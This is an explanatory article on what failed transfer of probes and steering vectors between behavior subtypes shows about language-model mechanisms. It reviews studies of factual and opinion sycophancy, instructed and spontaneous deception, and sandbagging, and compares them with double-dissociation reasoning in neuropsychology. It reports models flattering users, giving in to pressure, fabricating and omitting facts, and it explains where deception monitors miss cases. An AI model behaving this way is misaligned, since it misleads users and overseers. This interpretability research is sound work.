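# What failed transfer between behavior subtypes can and cannot prove about model mechanisms

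## What is a transfer test between behavior subtypes?

In a transfer test, researchers divide one of a language model's behaviors into subtypes, fit a detector or a control vector to the model's internal activity on one subtype, and then try it on another. If it works on both, they usually infer that the model represents the subtypes in a similar way, and if it fails on the second, they often infer distinct representations or mechanisms. The test is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior, but the design is older. *Multivariate cross-classification* (Kaplan, Man and Greening, 2015) reviewed brain-imaging experiments that use it. In the paper's example, people see or touch apples and bananas while a scanner records activity in a brain region. Researchers train a classifier to distinguish the fruits using activity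 recorded while people see them, then apply it to activity recorded while people touch them. Success suggests that the region represents the fruit in a way that does not depend on the sense.

The running example is sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with or flattery of its user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) divides excessive agreement into two subtypes. In factual sycophancy, the model first corrects a false claim and then, under pressure, accepts that the user was right. In opinion sycophancy, it first takes a neutral position and then endorses the user's opinion as its own. In one factual case, a user states that the Nile flows from the Atlantic into Lake Victoria. The assistant corrects this, the user replies "That's not correct", and the assistant apologizes for giving wrong information. In an opinion case,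 the user complains that museum curators are turning art history into marketing, and the assistant defends the curators until the user objects.

Baez and colleagues generated 3,000 such conversations per subtype and collected the final replies of two open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-5 labeled each reply, and a human annotator who checked a sample agreed with 88% of the labels. The researchers kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples for each model and subtype.

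### How researchers read and change activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the main series of activations, the residual stream, as a shared channel. Attention heads move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons transform it at each token. Both read from this channel and add their results back into it. Baez and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the token that closes the model's final reply.

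A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant b: score = w · h + b. Fitting the probe means choosing the weights w and the constant b so that sycophantic replies score high and the others low. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property but, as Barez and colleagues stress, not that the model uses that information.

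The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic reply higher than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the replies in reverse. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted a lie detector in a setting where true statements counted as lies. Its AUC on ordinary statements was about 0.28, and reversing its sign would give about 0.72.

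A difference-in-means vector needs no fitting. The researcher averages the activations h that accompany the behavior and subtracts the average of those that do not: v = mean(h with the behavior) − mean(h without it). Like a probe's weights, v is a direction, and h · v can serve as a score.

The same vector is called a steering vector when it is used to control the model. The researcher adds a multiple of v to the model's activations as it writes, h′ = h + αv, and counts how often the behavior occurs. The behavior should become more frequent when α is positive and less frequent when α is negative. If this happens, the direction has some causal influence on the behavior, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

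Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√d of zero, which is 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares this chance level with cosines of 0.44 and 0.52 between directions for deception with and without an instruction to deceive. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so two directions can differ clearly and still overlap far more than random directions typically do.

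Ablation means removing something from the model to see what changes. To ablate a direction w, a researcher subtracts from each activation h the part that lies along w: h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w. To ablate a component such as an attention head, the researcher replaces its output with zeros, an average, or its output on another input. If the behavior weakens, the removed part probably contributed to it, unless the ablation also damaged something else. If nothing changes, the model may still have been using that part but have another way to produce the behavior.

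### The transfer matrix

With two subtypes, a researcher fits two probes and tests each on new examples of both. The four scores make up a two-by-two transfer matrix. These are the matrices that Baez and colleagues obtained, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Probe trained on | AUC on factual sycophancy | AUC on opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | Opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
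| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

A probe's score on its own subtype is an in-domain score, and its score on any other subtype is a transfer score. It is best to read the in-domain scores first, because a low transfer score means little if no probe can find the property in the test data. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a deception probe scored only 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, while probes fitted directly to each of the three target datasets scored at least 0.869. The activations therefore contained information that the deception probe's direction did not capture.

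There are two ways to measure the loss in transfer, and they can disagree. A row comparison keeps the probe and changes the test data. In Gemma, the factual probe loses 0.07 when it moves to opinion sycophancy and the opinion probe loses 0.06 when it moves to factual sycophancy, so transfer looks about equal in both directions. A column comparison keeps the test data and changes the probe. On opinion sycophancy, the factual probe scores only 0.02 below the probe trained on opinion sycophancy, but on factual sycophancy the opinion probe scores 0.11 below the factual probe. Luikham uses the column comparison, dividing each transfer score by the in-domain score on the same test set, which avoids confusing a poor probe with a hard test.

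The same layout works for steering. The researcher builds a vector from each subtype, applies each vector to both subtypes, and records the change in the sycophancy rate instead of the AUC. A matrix can also cover more than two subtypes. Ying and colleagues filled a much larger one, with five kinds of truth and several kinds of lying.

A two-by-two matrix can come out in three ways:

- Transfer is good both ways, as in Gemma. Either probe will do a fair job on either subtype.
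- Transfer is poor both ways, as in Llama. Baez and colleagues liken this pattern to a double dissociation, neuropsychology's classic evidence that two mental processes are separate.
- Transfer is good one way only. Luikham fitted probes to sort replies into fabrication, omission and honesty. Those trained on spontaneous deception recognized every instructed fabrication and 92% of instructed omissions. In the reverse direction the figures were 16% and 39%.

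Transfer can also work in only one direction in brain imaging. Kaplan and colleagues describe a classifier that recognized performed hand actions after training on imagined ones, but not the reverse. They considered this asymmetry an unresolved methodological problem and recommended that researchers report both directions rather than only the better one.

The matrix has no threshold separating good transfer from poor transfer. For example, Llama's 0.70 is well above chance but well below the 0.91 that a factual probe achieves on the same data.

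### Four meanings of "distinct mechanisms"

When transfer is poor, the phrase "distinct mechanisms" comes easily, and it is hard to pin down. Barez and colleagues apply "mechanism" to any organization of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a behavior. That is broad enough to cover at least four claims, which run roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The directions fitted to the two subtypes differ.
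2. The model encodes the two subtypes differently.
3. Different components of the model produce them.
4. An intervention can change either subtype without changing the other.

Cosine similarity is enough to check whether two fitted directions differ. Baez and colleagues found a cosine similarity of +0.84 between their steering vectors in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Such vectors depend on the examples and the fitting method as well as the model, so a different dataset could yield a different pair from the same model.

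A difference in encoding is a property of the model's activations and doesn't depend on the probe. It would mean that the information marking factual capitulation is in a different place from the information marking opinion capitulation. Ying and colleagues stress that failed transfer may not show this, because the model may have a shared direction that the fitting did not find. It is also easy to mistake a difference in subject matter for a difference in encoding. Baez and colleagues could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly in both models, including Gemma, but they could do the same for non-sycophantic replies. A model's activations can differ between a conversation about a river and one about taste, and still represent giving in to the user the same way in both.

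The third claim concerns components, the parts of a model that do the computing, such as attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) could read sycophancy from several places in a model, but steering worked best in a small subset of attention heads in the middle layers. A circuit is a set of components and connections that causally produces a behavior. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate it to see whether the behavior weakens (necessity), and disable everything else to see whether the behavior remains (sufficiency). Small circuits rarely pass both tests cleanly, and Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior. The claim that two subtypes have distinct circuits is therefore about which components produce each one. A probe on the residual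 stream does not measure this directly, because the stream combines the outputs of all the components.

The most useful claim in practice is separate control, meaning that one behavior can be changed without changing another. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, point out that two features can lie in different directions without the model using them independently. They therefore steered one behavior at a time and measured the effect on the others. In Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed the most affected other behavior by 1.0. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, found that sycophantic agreement and agreement with true statements occupied different regions of the activation space in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but a vector meant to reduce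 sycophancy reduced both. Buchan allows that a more refined intervention might change one alone.

The order from weak to strong is therefore only approximate. A subtle enough intervention might change only one subtype even if both use the same attention heads, for instance by changing the input to those heads. So a study that shows the subtypes can be controlled separately still has to show that they use separate components.

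### Who needs to know which claim is true

A difference between fitted directions is enough to cause problems for someone who monitors a model by running a probe on its activations during use and raising an alarm when the score is high. A monitor trained on factual sycophancy in Llama would rank a sycophantic opinion reply above a non-sycophantic one only 61% of the time. The fix may be simple, since a single probe that Baez and colleagues trained on a mixture of both subtypes scored 0.92 on each. Whether the encodings differ matters when the monitor has to detect a subtype that nobody has collected examples of. If the model has a common signal for giving in to the user, a probe trained on better-chosen data might find it and cover the new subtype. If each subtype has its own signal, the monitor can be expected to detect only the subtypes its builder included.

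Anyone who corrects a model, by steering or retraining it, needs to know whether the subtypes are controlled separately. Suppose a correction reduces factual sycophancy on a benchmark. If the subtypes vary independently, opinion sycophancy may be as frequent as before, and a single "sycophancy score" won't show this. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which a correction is too broad and also suppresses agreement with users who are right. That happened in Buchan's experiment, where the steered model became less willing to affirm that the Earth is round. Steering each subtype separately can also work better. In Llama, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% with a separate vector for each subtype and to 14% with one combined vector, under the same limit on unusable replies.

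Components matter most to someone who wants to edit the model permanently. Disabling the attention heads behind factual sycophancy will leave opinion sycophancy intact if other heads produce it. If the same heads produce both, disabling them may reduce both but may also damage whatever else those heads do.

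## What have transfer studies of sycophancy and deception found?

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 compare kinds of sycophancy or deception. They test whether probes and steering vectors made for one kind work on another, or they compare the directions of those probes and vectors. Their conclusions range from distinct mechanisms to a partly universal signature of lying. These conclusions are hard to compare because the studies ran different tests. All six measured directions, most also tried to change the behavior, and only one compared components of the model.

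### Factual and opinion sycophancy

Baez and colleagues looked for a double dissociation between the two subtypes. They write that in a language model, this means showing that an intervention can change either behavior while leaving the other intact. This requires controlling each behavior separately, but much of their evidence is about fitted directions.

In each conversation, GPT-5-mini wrote the user's opening message and the assistant's first reply, and the researchers added one of ten blunt objections, such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma or Llama then wrote the final reply. GPT-5-mini cut off this reply after the model had stated its position, and the researchers dropped the longest and shortest examples until sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies had the same average length. Excluding replies that fitted neither label, Gemma gave in to the user in 74% of factual conversations and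 26% of opinion conversations, while Llama gave in in 34% of factual conversations and 44% of opinion conversations.

Baez and colleagues concluded from the small transfer losses in Gemma that the two representations are very similar. The losses in Llama were 0.30 for the factual probe and 0.22 for the opinion probe, and they concluded that the representations there are more distinct.

Two control experiments complicate this contrast. In one, a classifier given only the words of the replies reached an AUC of 0.97 on factual and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy in Gemma, almost as high as the probes, and 0.88 and 0.84 in Llama. The probes may therefore be partly detecting wording. In the other, factual and opinion conversations could be separated almost perfectly in both models, so the activations for the two subtypes differ as clearly in Gemma, where probes transfer, as in Llama, where they transfer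 poorly.

Baez and colleagues steered Gemma at layer 18 and Llama at layer 10, using only strengths at which no more than 10% of replies became unclassifiable. In Gemma, vectors applied to their own subtype changed the sycophancy rate by up to 68 percentage points for factual sycophancy and 80 for opinion sycophancy. Vectors applied to the other subtype had about the same effect, at 64 and 82 points. In Llama, the changes were 22 and 59 points within a subtype but only 11 and 19 points across subtypes. These cross-effects are smaller, but a strict double dissociation would require them to be close to zero.

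The claim about Llama was stronger in the first version of the paper. In that version, steering with the other subtype's vector lowered the rate of sycophancy instead of raising it, and the abstract, which is still in the workshop listing for Baez and colleagues, described the representations as "causally interfering". However, the Llama vectors barely affected even the subtype they came from, and the researchers attributed this to incidental features of the data. They had steered each model at its middle layer, and reported cosines between the two vectors of +0.68 in Gemma and −0.15 in Llama. A later version dropped "causally interfering" and reports cosines of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In this version, the Llama vectors do affect the subtype they came from.

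Compared with one combined vector, steering Llama with a separate vector for each subtype halved opinion sycophancy and lowered factual sycophancy from 11% to 9%. The subtypes evidently respond best to different directions, but this doesn't establish that either can change alone. The study gives good evidence that the fitted directions differ in Llama and partial evidence that the subtypes can be controlled separately. It doesn't show whether Llama encodes giving in to the user in two ways, and it didn't examine the model's components.

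### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Luikham compared deception that a prompt asks for with deception that a prompt only makes tempting. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a role, a fact and a question about that fact. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to answer honestly, to fabricate or to omit. In the spontaneous setting, it supplied a motive to deceive instead. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where an unguarded press has injured a worker, and reporting the injury would lead to a stop-work order and heavy fines. GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the spontaneous replies were deceptive. In a check on 120 replies, its labels matched a human rater's 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission.

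Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than in reverse. When the task was only to distinguish honest from deceptive replies, a probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.980 on instructed deception, compared with 1.000 for a probe trained on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.893 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.934 for one trained on spontaneous deception. Both losses are modest. The asymmetry becomes large only when the probe must also classify the type of deception. In that test, probes trained on instructed deception recognized 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

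The result also depends on the layer. In one run, the probe trained on instructed deception scored exactly at chance on spontaneous deception at layers 20 and 25, but 0.873 at layer 35. Researchers who tested only the earlier layers would have reported that transfer failed completely.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap in smaller and larger Llama models. For each example, the researchers compared a deceptive reply with a truthful one. Their detector scored the deceptive reply higher 90% to 100% of the time when the deception was prompted, but only 53% to 72% of the time when it was spontaneous. They did not take this as strong evidence of a faulty detector, because the spontaneous lies it missed were subtle.

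In Luikham's steering experiments, by contrast, directions from instructed deception usually worked better. The table gives the judge's average deception scores (0 to 100) when the direction was added to or subtracted from the model's activations at a strength of 1.

| Prompts | Kind of deception | Steering | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Fabrication | Add | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
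| Spontaneous | Fabrication | Subtract | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | Add | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Spontaneous | Omission | Subtract | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Instructed to be honest | Fabrication | Add | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed to be honest | Omission | Add | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| Instructed to deceive | Fabrication | Subtract | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed to deceive | Omission | Subtract | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

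The instructed direction had a larger effect than the spontaneous direction in six of the eight comparisons, and it produced more fabrication even on spontaneous prompts. Both exceptions were for omission on spontaneous prompts. Random directions of the same size left fabrication on spontaneous prompts between 3.9 and 7.3, so the large increases depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model.

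Detection and steering also worked best in different places. The most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception at that token had a balanced accuracy of only 0.530. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions from that token were almost perpendicular, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the angles may be different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that steering can transfer even when the cosine is low.

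Luikham concluded that deception in the two settings shares a substantial component, with asymmetries in both detection and control. The probes and cosine similarities show that the fitted directions partly differ. Steering with directions from either setting changed deception in both, which is evidence against separate control. The study does not identify the model components that produce either kind of deception.

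### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested more directly whether three behaviors can be controlled separately. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, and genuine agreement means repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. A single reply can contain both agreement and praise, as when a model calls the user brilliant and agrees that 18 − 12 = 5. The main data were arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer would reflect deference rather than ignorance.

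Whether sycophantic and genuine agreement have distinct directions depends on the layer. In Qwen3-30B, the two directions are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rises to a moderate value from layer 30. In the middle layers, the directions separate sycophantic from genuine agreement with an AUC above 0.97, whereas in early layers they mainly distinguish agreement from disagreement. The direction for praise is nearly perpendicular to both throughout the model.

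The researchers then steered each behavior in three models and recorded how the other two behaviors changed. Each cell below gives the average change in the steered behavior, followed by the average of the largest change in another behavior, in percentage points.

| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
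| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

These averages cover all layers, including many where steering does little. The share of layers with a clearly selective effect ranged from 11% to 63%. An effect counted as clearly selective if it was at least 3 points and at least three times the side effect.

The steering effects may look more selective than they are, because the design limited which side effects could appear. Before steering, the model already agreed with every true claim and almost never with a false one. A vector that increased all agreement could therefore raise only sycophantic agreement, and one that decreased all agreement could lower only genuine agreement. The evidence that praise is separate is less affected by this problem, since neither kind of agreement implies praise.

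The harder tests are therefore stronger evidence. On a benchmark that invites the model to endorse popular misconceptions, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its outputs before steering, so steering could raise or lower sycophantic agreement. The vector for sycophantic agreement changed its target 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behavior. For the genuine agreement vector, the ratio was 2.9. On a second benchmark, in which the user presses a false assumption over several turns, the sycophantic vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine vector. But the number of times the model reversed its position rose by 0.14 with one vector and 0.10 with the other, so that effect was hardly selective.

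Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed directions instead of adding them. For each behavior, they collected the directions from all the datasets, subtracted the part of every activation that lay along them, and checked which behaviors they could still detect. In later layers, detection of a behavior collapsed only when they removed that behavior's own directions. In the first ten layers, removing the directions for genuine agreement also weakened detection of sycophantic agreement. They could still selectively change the rate of one behavior by steering it after removing the directions for the other two.

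They concluded that the three behaviors have distinct, independently steerable representations, and that a shared label such as "sycophancy" does not guarantee a shared mechanism. Of the six studies, this one has the broadest evidence of separate control, and it also shows that the fitted directions differ in the middle layers. The researchers limit their conclusion to linear methods applied to the residual stream, so the behaviors may still share components. Selective steering in one experiment does not mean that every reasonable vector will be selective. Buchan's vector reduced sycophantic and genuine agreement together in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

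### From two subtypes to many kinds of deception

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probe designed for each kind of deception is the best detector of it. The study covered 16 kinds, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies, in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained each probe on pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model receives the same factual statement as its own reply, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to practice a particular kind of deception. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. The researchers discarded the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe could not rely on detecting whether the statement was true.

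Natarajan and colleagues then generated a test set for each kind of deception. The matched probe, the one designed for that kind, ranked in the top three on 8 of the 16 test sets. A random ranking of the 16 probes would put it there on about three, so matching helps. But on the other eight test sets, at least three probes designed for something else did better. The matched probe also beat a baseline probe, trained with a generic instruction to be honest or deceptive, on 12 of the 16. Many different probes did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, and the researchers suggest that the probes partly capture a common signal of deceptive intent.

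On ten richer datasets, the baseline probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single probe, which the researchers selected using separate examples, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best specialized probe for each dataset gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the baseline. The 0.108 is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each specialized probe after seeing its score on that dataset. But the gain isn't purely luck, since when they split each dataset in half and picked the best probe on one half, the same probe won on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6% by chance. Probes trained directly on the datasets scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations usually contained much more information than the transferred probes used.

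The wording of the instruction mattered most. Across 2,000 probes with different prompts, training facts, layers and token selections, the prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC and the choice of facts only 2.5%. A repeat with Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% for the prompt. But some prompts produced similar detectors. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97.

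Natarajan and colleagues concluded that deception detection is inherently heterogeneous and that organizations should choose probes to match the threats they face. The data support this as practical advice and show that the fitted directions differ in what they detect. The researchers also refer to different deceptive mechanisms, but they did not intervene on the model, so their experiments don't test whether types of deception can be controlled separately or depend on different components. On whether the model encodes these types separately, the researchers call for stronger causal evidence to distinguish signals for particular kinds of deception from a general signal of intent.

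Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting a partly universal geometry of deception. The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, mostly with simple factual questions and a role-play instruction to give a false answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, probes trained on lies about one topic (geography, science or history) had an AUC of 1.000 on lies about the other two. All the lies were prompted with the same role-play template and the honest answers with short, direct questions, and Nyoma warns that the probes may have learned this difference. The test also measured transfer between topics rather than kinds of deception, so it provides little evidence about subtypes.

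Nyoma then tested transfer between models. Activations can't be compared directly across models, because their activation spaces differ in size and arrangement. Nyoma therefore described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, which gave the same 48 measurements in every model. Probes trained on these measurements transferred among Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM2 models with a mean AUC of 0.933.

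The closest thing to a test between subtypes varied how the model was led to lie. In a bluffing game, the prompt told the model to make the user believe something false. A probe trained on role-play lies and tested on bluffs, or the reverse, had a mean AUC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. That is good transfer, but both kinds of lie were instructed, so the experiment did not test Luikham's hardest case, the move from instructed to spontaneous deception.

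A control for prompt length had mixed results. The role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length. A probe trained on English lies still scored 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 also held, at 0.87 to 0.90. But the AUC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero, which means the probe almost always ranked lies and honest answers in the wrong order. Padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, but Nyoma treats the cause of the reversal as unresolved.

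The deception direction failed to control whether Qwen lied. When Nyoma added it to the model's activations on eight questions that the model could answer, the model never gave a plausible false answer, and at high strengths its output became incoherent. Subtracting the direction from eight lying replies never made them truthful. *Rift* therefore provides evidence that similar directions detect different forms of instructed lying, but no evidence that the models use those directions to lie.

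The two sets of results are compatible. Nyoma transferred probes between instructed lies about simple facts, while Natarajan and colleagues also tested probes on deliberate underperformance and on a model under pressure to protect an employer. Probes can transfer well between instructed lies but poorly to the other two settings.

### Sycophancy and truthfulness

Genadi and colleagues compared sycophancy with a related behavior, truthfulness. They studied the form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer after the user doubts it. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to attract common misconceptions, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%. Steering selected attention heads reduced these rates to 34.4% for Gemma and 25.0% for Llama. Steering the residual stream left Gemma's rate at 41.2%, even though a probe there detected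 sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy.

The researchers then compared their sycophancy direction with a "truthful direction" that others had used in earlier work to make models answer more accurately. Within individual heads, the two had an average cosine of −0.22. The 32 heads where each was easiest to detect overlapped by 32%. Steering toward truthfulness improved Gemma's answers both before and after the user's challenge, but barely changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering against sycophancy made the model do this less often, with little effect on accuracy.

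From the limited overlap between directions, Genadi and colleagues inferred "related but distinct mechanisms". The cosine shows only that the fitted directions differ. The steering comparison is better evidence because it concerns whether the behaviors can be controlled separately. Theirs is the only one of the six studies to address components, but the overlap between heads is weak evidence that the components are separate. Gemma-3-4B has 272 attention heads, and two random sets of 32 would share about 12% of their members, so an overlap of 32% is well above chance. The researchers also chose the heads by how well a probe could read each behavior from them, which does not establish that those heads produce the behavior.

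In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) used system prompts to give a Gemma 2 model one of three motives for agreeing with people: warmth, a wish for approval, or fear of conflict. Across 948 social situations, a probe could distinguish the three perfectly from layer 14 onward, while a classifier that saw only the text of the replies was right 57.8% of the time. In their detailed findings, they report that the three modes largely share a set of attention heads and that only agreement out of warmth has specialized heads, although they write in the abstract that the modes rely on distinct attention circuitry.

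## How does neuropsychology argue from dissociations to separate systems?

Baez and colleagues took the idea of a double dissociation from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects thought and behavior. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955 while asking what the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, do for vision. Damage to both lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions that this finding leaves open: whether visual discrimination also depends on other brain areas, and whether the temporal lobes also serve other abilities.

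### What the second patient adds

Suppose a patient with damaged temporal lobes fails a test of visual discrimination but passes a similar test by touch. This is a single dissociation. It suggests that the temporal lobes serve sight and not touch, but Teuber pointed out that both abilities might depend on them, with sight the more vulnerable. He drew on Karl Lashley's work with brain-damaged rats. The rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half of it. A rat missing 30% would fail the complex maze and pass the simpler one, even if both habits depend on the same tissue.

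Teuber therefore wanted a second patient, with damage in a different place and the opposite pattern of results. The argument from the pair has four steps:

1. Patient A, with damage at one site, fails the visual test. Sight therefore depends on an area that includes this site.
2. Patient B, with damage at another site, passes the visual test. The area that sight depends on therefore doesn't extend to B's site.
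3. Patient B fails the touch test. Touch is therefore not simply the hardier ability, and greater vulnerability no longer explains why A lost only sight.
4. The same reasoning with the patients exchanged shows that touch depends on an area that includes B's site and not A's.

A single patient can never supply the third step. Even with that step, the argument covers only the abilities that researchers have tested. Teuber, for example, had no evidence on whether the temporal lobes also help people discriminate sounds.

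Research on memory in the 1960s shows how much a reverse case can matter. After surgery on both temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the standard model, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, because the surgery could have removed something else that long-term memory needs. Patient KF had the opposite problem after a head injury. KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. KF's results moved opinion toward a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store that was impaired in KF.

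Warrington and Shallice drew conclusions about the components of memory, whereas Teuber had asked about places in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychology, which grew out of such cases, kept this focus on the mind and dropped Teuber's requirement that the two patients have damage in different places.

### Two ways to lose the ability to read

Reading disorders provide one of the best-known double dissociations. People with surface dyslexia misread words whose spelling breaks the usual rules. *Surface dyslexia*, by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues, describes two patients who read "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek". They also confused words that sound alike, taking "route" to be part of a tree, as if working out the meaning from the sound. People with phonological dyslexia have the reverse difficulty. They can read most real words but not invented ones such as "slint", which healthy readers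 pronounce easily.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, uses patients KT and WB as extreme cases of the two disorders. The table also includes more detailed scores for KT from Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*.

| Material | KT (surface dyslexia) | WB (phonological dyslexia) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular words, such as "mint" | 100% of common words, 89% of rare words | 90% of real words overall |
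| Exception words, such as "pint" | 47% of common words, 26% of rare words | 90% of real words overall |
| Invented words, such as "slint" | 100% | None |

WB read nine in ten real words but failed completely on the invented words that KT read perfectly. KT's results alone could reflect a weakened reading system that still copes with easy material, but no single ranking of the material from easy to hard fits both patients. Each patient also did better than the other on one kind of material, which is hard to explain by different amounts of damage to one shared resource.

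The dual-route model explains the pair by proposing two routes from print to speech. A lexical route retrieves the pronunciation of a whole known word, and a non-lexical route assembles a pronunciation from the usual sounds of the letters. Either route can pronounce "mint", but only the lexical route gets "pint" right, and only the non-lexical route can pronounce "slint". A reader who loses the lexical route to damage should pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint", and about 85% of KT's errors on exception words were of this kind. If damage removes the non-lexical route instead, the reader should still be able to read real words but fail on invented ones, as WB did.

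Bullinaria points out that the same data also fit modules that work one after another instead of side by side. Davies describes a rival model that also has two routes. Its direct route from spelling to sound learns many exception words, and its other route, through meaning, only helps with them. Supporters of both models agree that damage can affect one kind of reading more than the other, but they disagree about what the separate parts do, and the double dissociation doesn't settle that. A researcher who found two separable parts behind sycophancy would have the same problem, because the labels "factual" and "opinion" might not describe what either part computes.

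### Three working assumptions

Getting from patients to the structure of the healthy mind requires some assumptions, and Davies names three.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of components that each contribute somewhat independently, like the units of a stereo system. It rules out a mind that works like maze learning in Lashley's rats, where the whole cortex contributes and only the amount of damage matters. The argument from dissociations also requires that an injury can affect one component without the others. If the tissue for every component were spread throughout the brain, almost any injury would damage them all, and double dissociations might never appear even in a modular mind.

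Subtractivity is the assumption that brain damage can remove or weaken components but cannot add new ones. Under this assumption, KT cannot be reading invented words with a new component that no healthy reader has. Patients may still find workarounds, but only ones that use components they had before the injury.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components, although some people's may work better than others'. It rules out the possibility that KT and WB had differently organized reading systems to begin with. Without this assumption, a double dissociation would combine a fact about one person's mind with a fact about another's, and the combination might not be true of anyone.

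Even among human readers, differences that predate an injury can mislead researchers. Plaut and colleagues compared KT with MP, another patient with surface dyslexia, who read 73% of rare exception words correctly against KT's 26%. They suggest that KT had relied more on word meaning before the injury, and so lost more when that support disappeared, rather than the more obvious explanation that KT had worse damage. Universality allows such differences of degree, but with them, the same damage can affect two people differently.

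### Objections to the inference

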